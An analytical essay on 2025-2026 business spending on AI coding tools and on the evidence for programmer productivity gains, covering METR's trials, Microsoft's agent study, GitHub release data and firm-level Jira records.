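Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. About 11% of that, $4 billion, went to AI for coding. Coding made up 55% of departmental AI spending, meaning spending on products for a particular department, such as engineering or marketing.

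The shares differ only because they are percentages of different totals. If $4 billion is 55% of departmental spending, that spending was about $7.3 billion. The other $30 billion or so went to things that Menlo doesn't assign to a department, such as general-purpose assistants and access to the models themselves.

Coding's 55% share of the $7.3 billion spent on departmental AI is higher than its share of all business spending on AI, because the $7.3 billion leaves out the general assistants that people use for emails, research and summaries. An engineer's coding tool counts as departmental, but a company-wide chatbot used for writing doesn't, even if the marketing team uses it most.

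The 11% is probably too low, because some of the other $30 billion paid for coding. Programmers use general chatbots for code, and some companies buy model access to build their own coding agents. If a fifth of that money went to coding, coding's total would be about $10 billion, or 27% of the $37 billion. The total may also count some money twice. Suppose a firm pays Cursor $100, and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 of it for tokens. A survey that records the $100 as spending on coding tools and the $60 as spending on model access would count $160, although the firm spent only $100.

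Menlo is an Anthropic investor, so it benefits if the market for AI coding looks large and Anthropic appears to lead it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which calls Menlo an interested party, reports that Menlo surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and credited Anthropic with 40% of enterprise spending on language models and 54% of the coding category. These figures may be right, but a few hundred executives recalling their budgets can give only a rough estimate of a $37 billion market.

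The figures are also out of date. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as Menlo's estimate for the entire business market in 2025. Menlo estimated the shares of spending when the market was a fraction of its present size and before much of Claude Code's growth.

### The claim of 50 to 60%

During 2026, people began to repeat the claim that Claude Code made up 50% to 60% of Anthropic's revenue. For example, AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* gives this range and attributes it to "reporting through the spring" without naming a report.

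The range is possible, but only if Claude Code's growth sped up considerably after February. Anthropic's run-rate had passed $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). A 50% to 60% share for Claude Code would have been $23.5 billion to $28 billion, or nine to eleven times its February level after 15 weeks. Claude Code's run-rate had roughly doubled in the first six weeks of the year. At that pace, it would have reached about $14 billion by late May, or 30% of the company's run-rate.

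Someone may have mistaken one of three similar figures for Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue. Menlo's 55% is coding's share of departmental spending across all suppliers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives 54% as Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market. Mentat (2026) reports that business customers account for over half of Claude Code's revenue.

A figure of 50% is easier to believe if it covers all coding, including API revenue from Cursor and others. A 30% share for Claude Code plus 10% to 20% for other companies' tools gives 40% to 50%. But people who repeat the range usually mean Claude Code alone, and without a named source, readers can't check what the original reporter counted.

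### Other coding tools and OpenAI

Claude Code is the largest of several coding businesses. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates annualised revenue of $2.5 billion for Claude Code by February 2026, $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex in January. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Cursor's revenue had passed $3 billion a year by June, but cites only "public data" for the figure.

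Sacra's three estimates add up to $5.5 billion, but that understates total spending on AI coding tools because it leaves out GitHub Copilot. It also leaves out the code that people get from ordinary chat subscriptions. Coding products have to pay for the models they run on, and part of Cursor's revenue goes to Anthropic, OpenAI and other model companies. Adding Cursor's $2 billion to Anthropic's $14 billion would therefore count some customer spending twice.

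The share of coding spending that goes to companies like Anthropic is changing. Sacra reports that Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download and adapt. When a Cursor customer uses Composer instead of Claude, the customer's spending on coding may stay the same while Anthropic's coding revenue falls. A drop in that revenue would therefore not necessarily mean that programmers were using AI less.

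OpenAI's revenue comes from a very different mix of customers than Anthropic's. 许, in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, reports estimates for both companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. By these estimates, OpenAI got more than 65% of its revenue from subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026, and consumers provided about 40% of its run-rate. Anthropic got an estimated 75% to 85% of its run-rate from usage-based sales and only about 5% from consumer subscriptions. The Anthropic estimate fits the prospectus, where usage-based sales were about 80% of revenue.

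Consumers mostly use ChatGPT for things other than coding, so coding probably makes up a much smaller share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. Some consumer revenue still comes from coding, because individual subscribers also use Codex.

Coding's share of the two companies' combined revenue therefore depends on their relative size. If coding were half of Anthropic's revenue and a tenth of OpenAI's, it would be 23% of the combined total when OpenAI was twice as large as Anthropic, and 30% when the two were the same size. So Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026 could have raised coding's share of AI spending even if neither company's customers changed what they did.

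### Companies and their AI bills

Some customers have started to worry about what AI costs. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that cost pressure on large companies will become acute, and observes that these companies already struggle to show the total cost of their AI. Fried reports that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and haven't made multiyear commitments, so they can cut their spending much faster than under a typical software contract.

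Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, but the accounts don't show a general retreat. Revenue rose even though price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced it by about $600 million in the third quarter, so customers were using much more at lower prices.

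Large companies may not feel much pressure to cut AI spending yet. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Companies that resell AI face more pressure, because models are a large part of what they spend to serve each customer. That gives Cursor a strong reason to build on a cheaper model.

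Companies sometimes switch AI providers for reasons other than saving money. Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic lost that revenue, but the lawyers using Spellbook still had AI help with their contracts.

Cutbacks can raise or lower coding's share of AI spending. Coding agents use many tokens, so a company trying to reduce a usage-based bill may move them to a cheaper model, which would lower coding's share without reducing the amount of code. Companies can also easily cancel unused chatbot subscriptions, which raises coding's share. For example, if a company spends $60,000 a month on coding agents and $40,000 on chat subscriptions, half of which go unused, canceling the unused half raises coding's share from 60% to 75% without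 changing how anyone there uses AI.

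## How much faster programmers work with AI

Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI makes programmers faster. In a 2023 trial, developers finished a small programming exercise in 56% less time with AI. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with it. Studies of newer coding agents mostly find gains. At Microsoft in early 2026, engineers who chose to use agents completed about a quarter more pull requests.

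These percentages can't be compared directly, because some studies time a task and others count what people produce in a week. A programmer who needs 56% less time per task can do 127% more tasks in the same hours. That is nearly five times as large a gain as a 26% rise in output, although 56% looks only about twice as large as 26%.

### Trials of autocomplete

Peng and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early trial of GitHub Copilot. They recruited developers through the freelancing site Upwork and asked them all to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, as 21% to 89%.

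The exercise was easy for AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the developers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. There was also no old code to understand. Someone repairing a ten-year-old payroll system may spend most of the day working out what the existing code does and only a few minutes typing. Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a smaller time saving, 21%, in a trial inside a company, though their task was also artificial.

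Cui and colleagues ran field trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests on average. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain.

This is better evidence about ordinary programming than the web server exercise, but the number of pull requests can rise without anyone producing more software, for example when a developer splits one large change into two. Other field trials have found no significant change in merged pull requests, according to a literature review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026).

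### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial that used real tasks and measured an outcome AI couldn't inflate. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

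Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to produce longer code or more pull requests could not improve the result.

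The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

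Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. An unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause, because developers who used a similar editor with and without AI were also slower with AI. The evidence was unclear on ten other explanations, including the possibility that some developers gave up speed because working with AI took less effort.

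The trial had only 16 developers, and its confidence interval ran from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been slight. Even a 2% slowdown would have left a 22-point gap between the actual effect and what developers believed. But the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects a new employee learning an unfamiliar system or a founder starting a small app. Becker and colleagues thought AI could bring substantial gains in such cases.

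### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

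METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

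Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 1.9 hours and the other four to half an hour. The total falls from 20 hours to 13.4, a saving of 33%. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of a trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%, from 12 hours to 11.4.

Other problems made the second trial hard to interpret. METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned mainly the hardest tasks, working without AI looked faster than it was. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took, because they worked on other things while the agents ran.

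*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favour large gains, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%. But the calculation models the missing developers on the most successful participants, so it can't account for developers who stayed away because AI had helped them even more.

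Changing the trial's design doesn't easily solve this. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the assignment, but even more people might refuse to risk weeks without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part. As working without AI becomes less normal, the developers who agree to it become less typical, and trials may underestimate the gain from AI by more each year.

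### Coding agents at Microsoft and on GitHub

Microsoft avoided the refusal problem by studying what its engineers did at work. In early 2026 it offered them Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands in a text window. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who used either tool in the second week of January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without it, based on engineers who never used the tools.

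Through the end of April, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. The researchers repeated the analysis as though the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no gain, which makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already rising faster than predicted before the rollout. Microsoft engineers had used older versions of Copilot for years, so the 24% is the gain from command-line agents on top of any gain from those tools.

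The gain in the Microsoft study didn't clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could easily be chance. He et al. had found that the gain from Cursor in open-source projects disappeared within three months. The Microsoft study is more relevant to current tools, but four months is a short time for code quality problems to show up.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of this increase is probably not due to the agents, because an engineer with no meetings has more time both to write code and to use an agent. Agent use and merged pull requests would then rise together even if the agent contributed little.

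The same comparison shows a 25% gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and an 11% gain for Claude Code. This is weak evidence that Copilot is better, because engineers weren't randomly assigned a tool and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The newest and longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between, though new employees would have merged more pull requests anyway as they settled in.

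Agents might change more than programmers' speed. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied whether Claude Code helps people program in languages they don't usually use. They followed 5,346 GitHub developers for 28 months and dated each developer's adoption by the first commit that listed Claude as a co-author. The developers used an average of 0.9 programming languages a month before adoption, and that rose by 2.5 in the month they adopted Claude Code.

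Some of the increase may come from the agent's own commits, but about two thirds of it remained when Quispe and Xu removed every commit that Claude had co-written. Developers who had worked in few languages also tried two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with wider experience, as we'd expect if the agent made unfamiliar languages easier to use.

A bigger problem is that programmers may adopt an AI tool because they have already decided to work in a new language. A Python programmer who decides to build an iPhone app, for example, may install Claude Code because the app has to be in Swift. Quispe and Xu therefore don't treat their estimates as settled evidence that the tool causes programmers to use new languages. If the effect is real, though, timed trials probably miss it, because people asked to list their usual tasks are unlikely to list ones in a language they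 can't write.

### What the 2026 meta-analysis found

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 results from 14 studies of programming productivity, published between 2022 and 2025, into one estimate. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58.

The unit is Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out results are. If tasks take two hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour, an effect of 0.33 saves about 20 minutes, or 17%. If the tasks vary less, the same effect saves fewer minutes. If results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.33 also means the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it.

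Maier and colleagues estimate that about 99% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3, so the average isn't a good prediction for any particular team.

Where the study took place explained about 36% of these differences. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, though the last two weren't distinguishable from zero.

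The choice of outcome may explain some of the rest. Nine studies measured completion time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code, but Maier and colleagues didn't test whether the outcome made a difference. Its effect would be hard to separate from that of the setting, because researchers can time people on a task in a laboratory, while public code repositories record commits but not hours worked.

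The average stayed about the same as Maier and colleagues added later studies, which they take as a sign that better models may not be the main source of gains. That conclusion seems too strong. Six of the 14 studies used GitHub Copilot, and the review's search for studies ended in 2025, so the data contain little about the agents programmers use now.

### Why estimates run from negative to large

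Converting every result to output makes the studies easier to compare. The last column assumes that people work the same number of hours with and without AI.

| Study | Who and what | Reported result | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers, one set exercise | 56% less time | +127% |
| Cui and colleagues | Employees, usual work | 26% more pull requests | +26% |
| Becker and colleagues | Experts, own projects, early 2025 | 19% more time | −16% |
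| METR, returning developers | Experts, own projects, late 2025 | 18% less time | +22% |
| METR, new recruits | Open-source developers, late 2025 | 4% less time | +4% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers who adopted agents | 24% more merged pull requests | +24% |

The kind of task explains much of the gap between the top row and the others. If a programmer spends a third of a job writing new code and AI cuts the time for that part by 56%, the whole job takes only 19% less time. The web server exercise was almost entirely new code, so the time saving applied to nearly all of the work.

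Counting lines of code can suggest a productivity gain even when AI slows developers down. In the first METR trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but they took longer to finish the tasks they had set themselves than they did without AI. Some of the extra lines may have been useful tests or documentation.

Estimates can be too low or too high depending on who takes part. The people who refused to join METR's second trial were probably those who gained most from AI, which made its estimate too low. At Microsoft, the people who adopted the tools were those who wanted them, so the 24% figure may be too high for engineers who would use them only because a manager insisted.

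Experience also affects how much AI helps. A suggestion may help a junior developer but save no time for a senior colleague who could have typed it just as quickly. Someone who has spent five years on a project has knowledge of it that the AI lacks. Experience with AI tools could help too, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

Finally, the tools have improved quickly. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to more than 70% by May 2025, according to Quispe and Xu. Later models are much stronger still. METR's returning developers offer the closest available comparison of the same people using older and newer tools, and they went from taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. Only ten of the original 16 came back, and their tasks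 had changed too, but the direction of the change is consistent with what the Microsoft study found a few months later.

Based on this evidence, a gain of about 20% to 25% in completed work seems a reasonable estimate for experienced engineers using agents in early 2026. That is probably too low for programmers using the best agents of late 2026, especially on new projects, but none of these studies measured their gains directly.

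### What programmers say about their own speed

Programmers report much larger gains than these. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

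There are good reasons to discount both answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views about AI. METR's own staff, who know about the gap in the 2025 trial, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

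Even 1.4 times is well above the 24% at Microsoft. The two groups did different work, and pull request counts leave out some benefits, such as quicker research. But the 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that both timed people and asked them about the same work, and their answers were too high by about 40 percentage points.

Estimates based on records of AI use depend less on memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in each transcript, and METR compared this with the time the staff member had been active. By this measure, AI made the staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used Claude Code.

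The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at a time on average, while the others usually ran one or slightly more. Running several agents could produce real gains, some of which the first METR trial may have missed because it assigned tasks one by one. However, when people checked a sample of transcripts, they usually estimated that the work would have taken less time without AI than the model had estimated. METR therefore treats the range as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the seven people became.

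The speedup also applies only to the hours spent coding. A researcher who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and no faster during four hours of meetings does 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, or 2.5 times as much, assuming the extra coding was worth doing.

### From faster tasks to value

It is hard to say how much a speed-up is worth because people choose different tasks when some become faster to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still splits the day evenly, the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests.

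With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value falls between the two, provided the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. If documents and pull requests are equally important and each is worth less without the other, value might be the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value would then rise from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

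As AI gets faster, the gap widens between the gain on the tasks programmers did before AI and the gain on the tasks they do with it. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. The gain is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while the gain in value is 124%. Transcripts give the highest figures because they record the new tasks. Trials in which people choose their tasks beforehand give figures closer to the gain on the old tasks. A report of a threefold speed-up and a measured gain of 25% could both be correct for the same person.

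METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". For example, an engineer might have an agent build a polished dashboard for data that a simple table would have shown well enough. METR checked eight pull requests by one staff member and found that three and a half were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. Pricing all those hours at a programmer's wage would greatly overstate what they were worth to METR.

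AI companies provide evidence beyond individual tasks, because outsiders can partly measure the progress of the models their programmers and researchers build. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in 2026, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. The doubling also includes AI's help with choosing and running experiments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of faster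 coding.

In most companies, faster coding creates work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Bugs and incidents may have started from a low base, so their faster growth doesn't mean they cancelled out the gains. But an hour that a programmer saves with an agent is worth much less if a colleague spends 40 minutes reviewing the result.

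## How much of the extra code becomes software people use

Only a small part of the extra code that programmers write with AI seems to become software that people use. After developers on GitHub adopted AI, their releases rose far less than their commits. App stores now get many more new apps, but total use of new apps has not risen. When firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote more code but didn't complete significantly more work. One company doubled its pull requests, but its reviewers could not keep up.

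### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's confidential records of who used GitHub Copilot. They dated each developer's adoption from subscription and usage records or from traces the tools leave, such as a Claude Code settings file or a pull request opened by Copilot's autonomous agent. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the following 30 weeks.

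The researchers looked a year back because many programmers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and comparing adopters with them would have hidden part of the effect. The matching pull request also helps, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, and busy programmers write more code anyway.

The table gives the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three generations.

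| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible | 30% |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a release. The main exception is that autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised pull requests more than commits. Autocomplete accounts for 10 percentage points of the 30% rise in releases, and interactive agents account for the other 20.

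The release figure is also the least certain. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but barely rose among adopters of Copilot's interactive agent or Codex. The sample includes only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, because each result is a percentage of the developer's earlier average. It therefore leaves out anyone who published their first program thanks to Claude Code, which could make the release figure too low.

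Averaging percentages could make the gains look too high, because it gives a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time engineer. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter, who already made about 50 times as many. Weighting the four quarters by their commits gives a gain of roughly 70% instead of 109%. The weighted figure is a better guide to economic value, since busy developers write most of the code.

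### How far to trust the GitHub figures

Some of the gain might arise because developers adopt new tools when they are already busy. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, soon went back to roughly their usual number of commits. Those who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at 23% more commits than usual, though Docker itself may have made them more productive. Busy periods therefore probably explain at most about a fifth of the 109% gain from interactive agents.

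The timing also suggests that the tools caused much of the gain. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits had levelled off by the autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The average commit didn't get shorter, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The field trials by Cui and colleagues also support the GitHub estimates less than Demirer and colleagues suggest. The trials found a 26% gain in pull requests, for which the GitHub estimate is only 11%. Demirer and colleagues treat the trial result as consistent with a different GitHub estimate, a 36% rise in commits from autocomplete.

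The biggest gap in the data is private code, such as a bank's payment system or a retailer's stock database, which never appears in public. Records from November 2025 show that public traces identified only 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent, though they captured 73% of those people's use of it. The study also doesn't measure quality directly. It counts a release that fixes one spelling mistake the same as one that rebuilds the whole program.

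### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces between 2020 and 2026 to see whether the public got more software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

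They could track use in every marketplace except SourceForge, through ratings on the App Store and downloads on Google Play and Chrome. For each month's new apps, they added up use in the first three months after launch. The total stayed roughly flat on the App Store and Google Play. It fell on Chrome, where it had already been falling before agents arrived. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The share of App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

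Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps haven't noticeably benefited consumers, either through new hits or through many niche apps that each suit a few people better. The claim about niche apps seems too strong. If the number of new App Store apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. A scheduling app that a small clinic builds for its own staff could also be worth a lot to the clinic without getting a rating.

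The marketplace figures also leave out improvements to existing software. If an airline's programmers use AI to fix the check-in page of an app from 2015, neither the number of new apps nor their use changes. Much professional programming is this kind of work.

It is also unclear from the data why the new apps attract so few people. They may be worse than earlier ones, or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention.

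### Why tripling the code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with the effort, mostly human, of turning it into something larger. At the pull request stage, for example, the inputs are commits and the work of assembling and reviewing them. A tool that only writes code multiplies the first input and leaves the second unchanged.

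The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is not far from fixed proportions.

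If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* while human effort stays the same, then with an elasticity of 0.25, this stage's output is multiplied by the cube root of 1 / (*w*/*A*³ + 1 − *w*). The weight on the previous stage, *w*, is the percentage by which this stage's output rises when the previous stage's output alone rises by 1%.

If the two inputs have equal weights, *w* is 0.5. Tripling the code gives 0.5/27 + 0.5, or about 0.519. One divided by that is 1.93, and its cube root is 1.24, so output rises by about 24%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the multiplier is the cube root of 2, or 1.26, so output rises by only 26%. Tripling the code gets nearly all of the possible gain because people can't review and assemble the rest.

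Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but the paper's estimates, which best fit the autocomplete results, are 0.75 for the previous stage and 0.25 for human effort. With these weights, tripling the code raises a single stage's output by 53%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. But code must pass through five more stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. Applying the formula five times to autocomplete's 228% rise in lines of code gives a 9% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. Starting from unlimited code also gives about 9%.

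Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so in this model they must help with later stages as well as speed up code writing. Later stages have fewer bottlenecks after them, so a small improvement there can be worth more than a very large one in code writing.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five results from 2022, assumed that every stage works the same way, and regard the exercise as only suggestive. The ceiling is also very sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited code could raise a stage's output by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, by 100% at 0.5 and by 700% at 0.75. The model also holds human effort fixed at each stage, whereas programmers who finish writing code early can spend the time they save on reviewing.

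### Completed work at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies the company software missing from public GitHub data. Its data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks, for about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

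Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some companies than at others. Chen and Stratton compared the change at firms that had just adopted it with the change at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI. It would be misleading if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just before a big product launch.

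Early AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions about it, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and these effects were clearly significant. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, at least partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who never opened the tool.

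Chen and Stratton measured completed work using Jira, a program in which teams list their tasks and mark them as resolved once the code is running in the live product. They counted both resolved tasks and "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither rise was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether teams were resolving larger tasks instead, they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time didn't change.

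This result doesn't show that the extra code was useless. The data can't exclude a 12% rise in completed work, which would be about half of the 23% rise in pull requests. Jira may also miss some benefits. In its comments on an early version of the paper, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the time they save for more testing or for tidying old code, and that cautious companies may keep AI on low-risk jobs such as old bugs. Jellyfish sells tools for managing the use of AI, so it has a reason to argue that the benefits exist. But its explanations are plausible, and cleaner code could speed up work done after the study ended.

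Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff had argued that AI produces code faster than developers can read it, and he thinks the new version supports him.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's pull requests rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

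Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their pull requests over nine months, average users increased theirs by 5% to 26%, and light users saw no increase. Heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause.

He and colleagues credit AI with a gain of about 46%, by comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month. The rest of the rise occurred among users and non-users of AI at the same time in early 2026. AI could have caused some or all of that too, for example through automatic code reviewers that everybody shared, so its contribution could be anywhere from 46% to 109%. Two stricter statistical methods give an average gain from adopting AI of only 14% to 18%, but they probably understate a gain that grows with use.

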